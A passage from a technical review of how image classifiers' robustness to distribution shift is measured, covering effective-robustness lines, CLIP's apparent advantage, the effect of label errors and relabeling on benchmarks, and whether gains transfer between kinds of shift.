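Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line, so extra data did not always help. To separate the amount of data from its variety, the researchers trained models on as few as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. These changes affected accuracy but not effective robustness. More images of the same kind don't seem to improve effective robustness, so variety is the likelier reason for the gains. But this is an inference by elimination, and the larger collections differ from ImageNet in many ways at once.

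Adversarial training shows why both measures are necessary. In another test on video, a model had to classify the frame it found hardest among nearly identical neighbors. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line on the two video sets. But their relative robustness, averaged over the ResNet-50 versions, was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training was better even on the hardest frames. Something similar may be true of CLIP, as *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the paper's tests on natural images.

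Robustness methods did much better on ImageNet-R's drawings, toys and other renditions. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort training images, gained 11.2 points of effective robustness. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points and also had a relative robustness of 5.7 points. The finding that most methods do not help is therefore strongest for photographs, and a gain on one kind of shift may not carry over to another.

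### Where the line breaks down

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern on other datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 models. Original accuracy explained over 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2 and on a repeat of CIFAR-10, and 98% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's design, size or training time changed its accuracy but kept the model on the same line. They transformed the accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which gives similar results to the logit.

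The model of image difficulty that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNetV2 may explain why such lines exist. Applying Φ⁻¹ to its accuracy formula for each test set and eliminating the classifier's skill gives a linear relation between the two transformed accuracies, however difficult the sets are. So if classifiers differ only in their level of one general skill, they must all lie on a line, and a classifier above the line has some ability that the others lack.

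Miller and colleagues derive a line from a different model, in which the images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. The result requires that this direction be unrelated to the classifiers. It can fail if someone chooses the shift with the classifiers in mind, or if a classifier's training data contain information about the shift. Both happen in practice:

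- ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. One straight line can't fit both groups.
- On wildlife photos from new camera locations, models that first trained on ImageNet follow a different line from models that trained only on wildlife photos.

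Other failures have less obvious causes. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals score anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, so a single model's distance from a fitted line means little there. The line explains only 44% of the variation when random noise is added to CIFAR-10 images, but 93% when the noise has the same statistical structure as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noise in the training data can even make the trend negative.

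A claim about effective robustness needs a list of the models used to fit the line, and a plot or measure of how closely the line fits them. If the standard models don't lie close to the line, the "expected" accuracy is not a useful baseline.

### Why is CLIP above the line?

CLIP was the first model to score far above the line on many natural shifts. According to Fang and colleagues, it loses about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12. It differs from those models in several ways, including its 400 million training images, its use of captions and the way it learns to match images with text.

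Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images and their text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with ImageNet's labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, so captions added no robustness.

They also ran the reverse experiment with YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP models do gain effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to recognize the ImageNet classes using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained with full captions. The two experiments are strong evidence that CLIP's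 robustness comes from its training images.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues question whether CLIP has a robustness advantage at all. ImageNet resembles the training data of ImageNet models but not of CLIP, so it can't serve as the original test set for both. They made a second test set from YFCC and compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the original test set, but the ImageNet models did when the YFCC test set was used instead. In both comparisons, the models that seemed more robust were the ones trained on data that didn't match the original test set.

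Their solution is to use both original test sets and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = *w*₁ × logit(accuracy on set 1) + *w*₂ × logit(accuracy on set 2) + *b*

They applied this to models trained on ImageNet and models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. When they used only ImageNet as the original set and fitted one line to all the models, the LAION models averaged 6.0 points above the line and the ImageNet models 5.1 points below it. With the plane, both averages were almost exactly zero, and the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R rose from 22% to 98%.

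Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models they evaluated with it, which favors small values of average effective robustness. Their results for downloaded OpenCLIP models are better evidence because those models were not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

Shi and colleagues show that a model's accuracy under distribution shift is largely predictable from its accuracy on data like its own training data. This does not change how well CLIP recognizes sketches, and someone choosing a model to classify them would still choose CLIP over an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. LAION contains many drawings, so a test set made from LAION probably does too, and adjusting for accuracy on that test set partly adjusts for the ability to recognize sketches.

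CLIP might also do well because its training data contain the test images or close copies of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They added ImageNet's training images to LAION, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, which came to 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The ImageNet line gives only about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so close copies explain little of CLIP's lead.

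Many other drawings remained in the training data, however. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of a similarly filtered training set consisted of renditions. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, then used it to build training sets with and without renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. All the models below trained on 57 million images:

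| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions did about as well on photographs as ordinary CLIP but lost more than half of its accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so it may well persist at larger sizes. The model trained only on photographs was as far above the ImageNet line as ordinary CLIP was on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but it was much closer to the line on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

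Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP's lead on sketches depends mostly on training on other drawings, and hardly at all on training on the test images. ImageNet-Sketch is therefore not much of a distribution shift for CLIP. CLIP's lead on photographic test sets needs another explanation, such as a wider variety of training photographs or the mismatch that Shi and colleagues describe.

The same problem affects methods that start from CLIP and then train further for domain generalization. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its label before this further training. Accuracy afterwards was nearly perfect on the best-matched images and close to zero on the worst-matched ones. Recent methods did no better than older ones on poorly matched images. A wrong label can also cause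 a poor match, so the labels of these images need to be checked before the low accuracy is attributed to the methods.

### What label errors do to the line

Label errors affect effective robustness less than they affect an accuracy drop, provided the errors affect all models alike. With random errors and many classes, each measured accuracy is the true accuracy times 1 − *e*, where *e* is the fraction of wrong labels in the test set. The standard models' points therefore all move by the same rule, and the curve through them moves too. A model's distance from that curve is multiplied by the shifted set's 1 − *e*, as an ordinary accuracy gain would be. If 15% of the shifted set's labels are wrong, 3 points of effective robustness are measured as about 2.6.

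Extra wrong labels on the shifted set mostly lower the whole line, as do images that are harder for every model. The matching error that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2 can therefore account for much of the accuracy drop while hardly changing which models lie above the line.

The line does not absorb random errors completely, because they also lower the highest possible score from 100% to 1 − *e*. The logit scale assumes a ceiling of 100%, so points that form a straight line with correct labels form a curve with wrong ones. For example, suppose that four standard models have true original accuracies of 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, and lie exactly on the line with *w* = 0.908 and *b* = −0.479. A researcher fits a new line to their measured scores and uses it to judge a model with a true original accuracy of 95%, which also lies exactly on the true line:

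| Wrong labels, original and shifted set | Expected shifted score | Measured shifted score | Spurious effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 12% | 76.9% | 79.2% | +2.3 |
| 12% and 5% | 81.6% | 85.5% | +3.9 |
| 5% and 12% | 79.5% | 79.2% | −0.3 |

The first two rows show gains as large as those Taori and colleagues found for models trained on more data, even though the best model in this example has no effective robustness. The real distortion is probably smaller, because models match some of ImageNet's wrong labels, which raises the accuracy ceiling, and because Taori and colleagues fitted their line to more accurate models than these. Still, a gain of 1 or 2 points at the top of the accuracy range is weak evidence of robustness until someone checks it on corrected labels.

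Errors that affect one family of models more than another are a bigger problem, because the line doesn't account for them. In the earlier example of images with several valid labels, an ImageNet-trained classifier and an equally accurate zero-shot model scored 84.6% and 80.6%. Suppose these are their scores on the original set, and the shifted set has one object per image and both models do equally well on it. The example line predicts shifted scores of 74.4% and 69.3%, respectively. The zero-shot model therefore appears to have 5.1 points more effective robustness, only because it never learned ImageNet's labeling patterns.

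This effect largely cancels among ImageNet-trained models. Miller and colleagues note that ordinary and multi-label accuracy also follow a linear trend, so rescoring tends to move these models together. The effect could account for part of CLIP's 6-point advantage on ImageNetV2. But ImageNetV2 was built with ImageNet's procedure, so ImageNet-trained models probably keep much of their labeling advantage there, which would make the distortion smaller than in the example. Labeling habits are very unlikely to explain a 30-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch.

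Label errors may also have affected the correction that Shi and colleagues proposed, but in the opposite direction. They labeled their YFCC and LAION test images automatically, by matching captions with class names, so an image may be labeled "church" because its caption mentions one, even if it shows only the graveyard. Models trained on such captions can learn to repeat these errors, which would raise their score on the caption-based test set and therefore their expected shifted accuracy. The method would then understate their effective robustness, and measuring by how much would require human labels.

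Images that don't belong in a test set can have a similar effect even if their labels are right. Some of the supposed renditions in ImageNet-R and similar sets are ordinary photographs, which a model trained only on photographs can recognize easily. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the test sets, that model's score fell by 4.2 points, while the score of the model trained on both photographs and renditions rose by 0.3. The measured benefit of training on renditions grew from 18.5 to 23.0 points. Some of this change may come from the removal of ambiguous images, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

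## Do robustness gains survive corrected test labels?

Relabeling a test set can change models' scores, their ranking, and whether a model looks more or less robust than its original accuracy predicts (its effective robustness). ReImageNet, the latest relabeling of ImageNet, raised the scores of ten models by between 0.05 and 6.1 points. Relabeling has mostly preserved rankings, except among models that scored close together or had learned from different kinds of labels. Only one study appears to have checked whether a claim of positive or negative effective robustness keeps its sign after relabeling. The sign did change, but mainly because the benchmark mixes two very different kinds of images.

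### Gains in ordinary accuracy

The earliest evidence comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer et al.), which compared models' scores on ImageNet itself under the original labels and under ReaL. Each extra point of original accuracy corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half, so about half of the newer models' gains disappeared under ReaL.

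Gains that shrink after label correction suggest that the models with higher original scores also match ImageNet's labeling patterns more often. They may repeat more of its wrong labels, or more often name the designated object when several labels are valid. Random label errors can't explain the shrinkage, because they reduce measured gains, so correcting them should make the gains larger. ReaL is also missing some valid answers, which may slightly lower the newest models' scores.

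Beyer and colleagues then looked for labeling habits directly, in 253 classes whose images often have several valid labels. For example, most "desktop computer" images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose among the valid labels at random would match the original label on about 30% of these images, but two of the best models matched it on 71%. The much older VGG-16 reached 60%, so most of this advantage over random choice is not new. The advantage also need not come from the labels, because a search for "desktop computer" tends to return pictures with the computer in the foreground, and a model that names the most prominent object would also beat random choice.

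Gains shrink similarly on ImageNetV2. When Anzaku and colleagues scored 57 strong models with their new labels for that test set, each extra point of ordinary accuracy was associated with an extra 0.58 points of multi-label accuracy. Ordinary accuracy explained 76% of the variation in multi-label accuracy, so it was still a fairly good guide to which models were better, but it overstated the differences between them.

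### When does the order of models change?

Researchers often cite Northcutt and colleagues for the claim that label errors change model rankings. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets, from 0.15% in MNIST to 10.1% in QuickDraw. These estimates are low because crowd workers checked only examples that an algorithm had flagged. Experts who looked at unflagged ImageNet images found problems with 16% of the labels, though more than half of the images with problems simply had several valid labels.

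As described earlier, correcting the labels changed the order of models on the mislabeled ImageNet images but not on the whole validation set. To find out how many mislabeled images it takes to change the order, the researchers deleted correctly labeled images at random, raising the mislabeled share above its original 2.9%. Under corrected labels, the smaller ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when the share reached about 9%.

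For the two models to cross at 9%, ResNet-18's lead on the mislabeled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others. The simulation assumes that a dataset with more errors would have more of the same kind, which is doubtful because the flagged images came from a search that used ResNet-50's predictions. ReImageNet finds a wrong original label on 8.6% of the images that show an ImageNet class, close to the crossing point, but the additional errors may not favor ResNet-18.

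Benchmarks built with a failure screen offer a more realistic test, because the screen also raises the share of mislabeled images. In the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, about a third of the images have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo still found that correcting the labels hardly changed the order of 103 models. The results support Northcutt and colleagues' finding that models reproduce label errors, but they suggest that large changes in ranking are rare.

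A relabeling can also distort a comparison if it examines one model's answers more thoroughly than another's. This happened temporarily in the work of Vasudevan and colleagues. Their review, described earlier, removed about 44% of the apparent mistakes of a large model called ViT-3B and raised its multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. They then tested a second model, Greedy Soups, on the updated labels:

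| | ViT-3B's errors | Greedy Soups' errors | Greedy Soups' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reviewing only ViT-3B's mistakes | 378 | 341 | 0.2 points |
| After also reviewing Greedy Soups' new answers | 378 | 249 | 0.7 points |

Greedy Soups gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed, and the scoring counted them all as wrong. The reviewers found that 82 were correct and that another 10 involved a problematic label or image. The measured gain more than tripled once both models had received the same scrutiny. A new method faces the same disadvantage when it is tested on labels completed using older models' answers.

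The group also sampled 100 of ViT-3B's more than 900 apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2. In 47 cases, the model's answer was correct or the label had a problem, a share statistically indistinguishable from the 44% on ImageNet. If correction removes nearly half of the errors on both test sets, it would also cut ViT-3B's accuracy drop between them roughly in half. About 40% of the model's remaining mistakes on each set were ones that a person who knew the classes would not make.

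The reviewers looked only at apparent mistakes, so they could not find cases where a model had matched a wrong label. Their corrections therefore resemble lenient scoring, and the corrected accuracies may be somewhat too high.

### Why do models trained on ImageNet's labels gain least?

ReImageNet covers every validation image, so it also corrects the scoring of wrong answers that matched the original labels. Volkov and colleagues used it to score ten models strictly, leaving out images with no valid class. The last two columns below are derived from their published accuracies on different groups of images. These columns cover only the 19,429 images with a wrong original label or several valid labels, because the correction doesn't change scores on the rest.

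| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change | Affected images, original labels | Affected images, ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 59.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 60.2% | 72.8% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 77.1% | 80.0% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 83.1% | 83.2% |

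Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 are multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images. SigLIP2-g is a zero-shot image-text model, and the last two are classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the corrections help models more when they rely less on supervised training.

EVA-02's accuracy rises very little under the corrected labels because its gains and losses roughly cancel. On images with several valid labels, it usually predicted the original label already, so accepting the others adds few correct answers. On mislabeled images, some of its predictions are newly counted as correct, while those that matched the wrong original label are now counted as errors. The published figures imply that its prediction matched the original label on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabeled images that show some ImageNet class. ReImageNet may be wrong about some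 of these images, and others may mislead both people and models.

Accuracy may also explain some of the difference in gains, since a model with few errors has little to gain. It can't explain all of it, because SigLIP2-g and EfficientNetV2 started out almost equally accurate and SigLIP2-g gained about twice as much. An earlier experiment by Kisel and colleagues on 625 classes gives similar evidence from two versions of DINOv3. One classified each image by looking up the labels of the most similar ImageNet training images, and it gained 1.4 points from corrected labels. The other matched images with class names in text and gained 4.1 points. The two networks differed in size, but the comparison suggests that a model's use of ImageNet's labels matters as well as its accuracy.

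The largest gain in that experiment, 10.8 points for the multimodal model PaliGemma 2, is partly due to scoring, because Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid class. A model that had rarely matched the original labels on those images could gain up to 4.3 points this way. Volkov and colleagues excluded such images, so their smaller gains are more reliable.

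The correction also changed the order of some models. SigLIP2-g went from 0.3 points behind EfficientNetV2 to 0.8 points ahead. It also leads by 0.4 points on the images where the original label is the only valid one, which suggests that the new order is right. Two smaller SigLIP models also passed classifiers that had used ImageNet's labels, in three pairings. SigLIP2 finished 0.7 points ahead of DINOv3, but the other two leads were only about 0.2 points, which could be chance. By contrast, wrong labels explained only part of GPT-5.4's gap to EVA-02, which fell from 18.8 points to 13.7 after correction.

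Correcting test labels helps some kinds of models more than others, which can change their measured robustness. If researchers corrected only the ImageNet labels, zero-shot models would score higher on ImageNet, so the fitted line would predict higher accuracy for them under a shift and their effective robustness would fall. Correcting only the shifted test set could have the opposite effect, which complicates the one direct test.

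### The direct test on ImageNet-Hard

Guo measured effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a model's original accuracy predicts, before and after correcting the answers to ImageNet-Hard. The baseline was a line fitted to 67 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, with a new line for each version of the answers. Guo then measured how far 22 zero-shot image-text models were above or below it on average:

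| Images | Who corrected the answers | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | People and AI judges | −3.7 points | +2.1 points |
| From ImageNet | People (ReImageNet) | −12.5 points | −8.4 points |
| From other sources | AI judges | +6.5 points | +14.7 points |

On the whole benchmark, the zero-shot models seemed less robust than expected before correction and more robust than expected after it. The 95% interval for the corrected figure is 1.5 to 2.7, so sampling error doesn't explain the change of sign. The figure for another 14 models, pretrained on very large image collections and then adapted to ImageNet, rose from +1.3 to +2.8 points.

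However, the sign did not change in either part of the benchmark. Both before and after correction, the zero-shot models were below the line on the ImageNet images and above it on the others. Correction raised both averages, and this moved the overall figure from negative to positive because the benchmark contains 54% ImageNet images and 46% others. With either set of labels, the overall figure would have been negative if only a quarter of the images had come from other sources, and positive if three quarters had. The claim that zero-shot models are less robust on ImageNet-Hard therefore depended on the mix of images, even with the original labels.

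The ImageNet half is also a poor test of robustness to a shift. Most of its images are unchanged copies of ImageNet validation images, which resemble the training data of the classifiers that define the line. CLIP's failures also determined which images entered the benchmark, and other image-text models probably fail on many of the same ones. The −8.4 points could come largely from these two choices. The other half consists mainly of sketches and ObjectNet photos, which differ more from ImageNet. The zero-shot models already had an advantage on that half under the original answers.

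### Could the AI judges have favored image-text models?

The advantage on sketches and ObjectNet photos more than doubled after correction, but AI models supplied those corrections. Three classifiers, one of them an image-text model, had suggested up to four alternative classes for each image. The two AI judges then received these alternatives with the accepted answers. If both judges rejected the accepted answers and chose the same alternative, Guo added it to the accepted answers.

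This creates a risk of circularity. If the image-text model mistakes a sketched cello for a violin and both judges accept "violin", every other image-text model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. The judges also learned from images and text, so they may make similar mistakes. Even if every added answer is right, the method can favor models whose correct answers appear among the suggestions, because a correct class that none of the three classifiers suggested could not become an accepted answer.

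Guo's checks address only part of this problem. Without the three models that made suggestions, the average still moved from −3.9 to +1.9 points, but related image-text models remained in the comparison. On a sample of ImageNet-Hard, correction raised the accuracy of the three suggesting models by 9.6 points, compared with 8.7 for other top models, so any direct benefit to them was small. In a separate check on ImageNet images, hiding the suggestions lowered the share of labels the judges rejected only from 38% to 35%. That check tested whether the judges could recognize a wrong label but did not test whether they picked the right replacement.

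Human involvement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to reconsider about 3,000 difficult images and showed them anonymous suggestions, including GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% under the first labels to 55% under the revised ones. Many of the revisions were surely improvements, but annotators may also have accepted some suggestions that were plausible but wrong. ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, so even the human-corrected half of Guo's test may slightly favor image-text models.

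The 4.1-point increase on that half is still the best evidence that wrong labels made zero-shot models look less robust than they are. The 8.2-point increase on the other half is less certain. Guo's volunteer annotator judged whether the labels on a sample of those images were right but did not name replacements, so nobody can rescore the models from those judgments alone. To make rescoring possible, people would need to choose the correct classes without seeing any model's suggestions.

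### How the choice of scoring affects the result

Guo corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard but kept the original labels for ImageNet accuracy. The ReImageNet results suggest that this favors the zero-shot models. On the ImageNetV2 line from the earlier example, using corrected ImageNet labels would raise the expected score by 3.2 points for SigLIP2-g and by 1.6 for EfficientNetV2. SigLIP2-g would therefore lose about 1.6 points of effective robustness relative to EfficientNetV2. ImageNet-Hard has a different line, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but a similar loss would cancel most of the +2.1 points.

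Lenient scoring may have had the opposite effect. Guo used it for the robustness analysis, so models still got credit for matching wrong labels. Classifiers trained on ImageNet probably receive more of this credit, at least on ImageNet's own images. The credit can be large. The best model's gain on the ImageNet half was 8.0 points under lenient scoring but only 1.0 under strict scoring. Guo did not report effective robustness under strict scoring. With strict scoring and corrected labels for both ImageNet and ImageNet-Hard, the overall average could be positive or negative.

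The order of models by accuracy was much more stable than their order by effective robustness. Guo measured stability with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. Ignoring ties,

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

For accuracy on the whole benchmark, τ was 0.90, so correction reversed about 5% of pairs. On the ImageNet half, τ was 0.95 under lenient scoring and 0.93 under strict scoring. For effective robustness on the whole benchmark, τ was only 0.51, so correction reversed about a quarter of the pairs.

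The difference is partly due to scale. The models range from AlexNet to some of the best recent classifiers, so most pairs are far apart in accuracy. Effective robustness removes the part of accuracy that the line predicts, which leaves differences of a few points. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points in accuracy but only 2 points in effective robustness. A correction that helps the second model by 3 points reverses their order by effective robustness but not by accuracy. A high rank correlation for accuracy is therefore no evidence that a ranking by robustness will survive correction.

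### What about other shifted test sets?

No other study appears to have compared effective robustness before and after a relabeling. The data that would make this possible differ from one test set to the next:

| Test set | Corrected labels | Scores with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Human relabeling of all images | Accuracy, but apparently not effective robustness |
| ImageNet-A | AI judges' answers for 600 images | Accuracy on that sample |
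| ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet | No full human relabeling found | None found |
| ImageNet-C | ReImageNet could supply them | None found |

On ImageNet-A, the best model's accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 91.9%, and the ranking barely changed. This result is not reassuring, because the judges had missed almost all the wrong labels that a person found. ImageNet-C would be the easiest set to rescore, because it consists of distorted copies of images that ReImageNet already covers. Researchers would only need to exclude images too distorted for the labeled objects to be recognizable.

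The 410 renditions with one valid label in ReImageNet also form a small shifted test set. Volkov and colleagues found that SigLIP2-g is 0.9 points more accurate than EfficientNetV2 on all images with one valid label. On the renditions, it is 6.8 points more accurate (85.9% against 79.0%), with a margin of error of at most about 6 points. The two groups of images contain different mixtures of classes, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that image-text models keep their advantage on renditions when people have checked the labels. Models trained on ImageNet's labels can also do well on renditions, since EVA-02, which was trained on them, scored highest, at 87.3%.

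Object detection, in which a model must find and name every object in an image, shows how much annotation rules can affect comparisons between trained and zero-shot models. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabeled images from four datasets. They scored detectors by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. The largest changes occurred on KITTI, a collection of street scenes:

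| Detector | How it learned the task | Original annotations | New annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Trained on the original annotations | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Trained on the original annotations | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | Finds objects from text descriptions | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Grounding DINO went from far behind to clearly ahead under the new annotations, which contain 60% more objects. Many of the added objects are small or in areas that the original annotators had marked for evaluators to ignore. Detectors trained on the original annotations had learned to leave such objects out, and the new scoring penalizes them for it. The original scoring had penalized Grounding DINO for reporting objects that were really there. Which detector is better depends on which objects a user wants to find, and someone who doesn't care about distant cars might still prefer RT-DETR-L.

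Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable. On COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday scenes, Grounding DINO led under both sets of annotations. On Cityscapes, however, it rose from fourth to second of six detectors, although the new annotations added only 5% more objects. A modest change in the annotations can therefore reorder detectors that learned the task in different ways.

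## Does a gain on one kind of shift carry over to another?

Correcting a test set's labels shows whether a gain on that test set is real, but not whether the method helps on others. Gains have mostly carried over when two shifts change images in similar ways, for example from artificial blur to real blur. Comparisons between methods also depend heavily on how researchers pretrained the models and how they chose among versions of each one.

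### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

Artificial shifts, such as the corruptions in ImageNet-C, are convenient because researchers can change one property of an image at a time. But most users care about natural shifts, so a gain on ImageNet-C matters mainly if it predicts gains on those.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions and adversarial attacks hardly carries over to ImageNetV2. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than robustness to others did, but models trained on blurred or brightened images still gained little on new photographs. The correlations would probably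 be low even if the two kinds of robustness were related, because most of these models lie close to the fitted line on ImageNetV2, which leaves little variation to predict.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues were more optimistic in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They introduced ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, and used it to test several ways of training a ResNet-50. These included DeepAugment, which passes training images through an image-processing network whose weights and internal signals have been randomly distorted, and AugMix, which combines simple distortions.

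| Training | Original images, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 points |
| Pretraining on about ten times as many labeled images | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 points |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 points |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on the renditions by 10.7 points without changing it on the original images, so the gain didn't come from a better classifier overall. The combination also raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 points and did best on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, where every method that had helped on ImageNet-C helped again. Of the methods in the table, adversarial training had the smallest drop in accuracy from the original images to the renditions, but it made the most errors on both.

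The gains did not extend to every natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to recognize 20 types of business from Google Street View images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Accuracy was 72.8% on similar images and 71.4% on images from an older camera, but 43.3% on images from France. The best augmentation, AugMix, added 1.3 points on the French images and 0.6 points on the similar images. The other augmentations lowered accuracy on the French images. On clothing photos with different zoom, viewpoint or occlusion, augmentation helped about as much on the original test set as on the shifted ones.

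The storefront labels came from Google Maps listings, through machine learning and human annotation, and their error rate is unknown. Label errors alone could explain the French result only if about 40% of the French labels were wrong and all the original labels were correct. That seems unlikely, but a few points of the drop could come from label errors. The researchers' explanation is that French shops and buildings look different.

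These results are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues. DeepAugment and AugMix mainly disrupt textures and fine detail, which also differ in drawings and blurry photos. ImageNetV2 contains photographs with ordinary textures, so the methods have little to correct there. Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R and wrote that particular artificial shifts might still predict particular natural ones. Their evidence counts only against using average accuracy on corruptions as a general measure of robustness.

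A gain from extra training data can also appear to carry over to a new shift when the data already included similar images. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram images raised its ImageNet-R accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%. But Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for that model. The same doubt applies to CLIP's lead on drawings.

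### Changing one thing at a time

Natural test sets usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied three of these differences separately in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Every image had at least two known attributes, such as an object's shape and color. The model had to predict one of them, and the researchers controlled how the other was distributed in the training data. In the test set, all combinations of the two were equally common.

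| Shift | Example, for a model that predicts shape | What worked best overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most hearts in the training data are red | CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different attribute |
| Scarce data | Very few training objects are red | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Missing data | No training object is red | Pretraining, and standard image augmentation |

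Even knowing the kind of shift was not enough to choose a method. For missing data, pretraining helped on the artificial datasets but not on the tissue images of Camelyon17. Random color changes lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 but were essential on two datasets of artificial objects. When models had to predict color instead of shape in one dataset, every method handled missing data perfectly.

Wiles and colleagues also varied label noise and the size of the training set. The methods' relative performance stayed fairly consistent as noise increased, but several augmentation methods did poorly when data were scarce. They added this noise themselves and did not relabel any test set, so the result doesn't show how real errors in test labels affect the comparison.

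### Do specialized methods beat standard training?

Many papers reported gains from specialized domain generalization methods, which use the differences between the training sources, or domains. But the papers used different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They trained 45,900 networks on it to compare eight specialized methods with standard training, which minimizes the average error on all the training data.

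DomainBed has seven datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, and three (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet) mix photographs with drawings or other styles. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photos from four camera locations. In each run, the researchers left out one domain for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings for each method and picked one by each of three rules:

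- **Training-domain validation** picks the model that is most accurate on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains with one training domain missing, tests on that domain, and repeats this for each of them. It picks the settings with the best average.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the model that is most accurate on a sample from the test domain. This uses information that a real user would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

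The table gives average accuracy across all seven datasets, then accuracy on one of them, Colored MNIST. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain.
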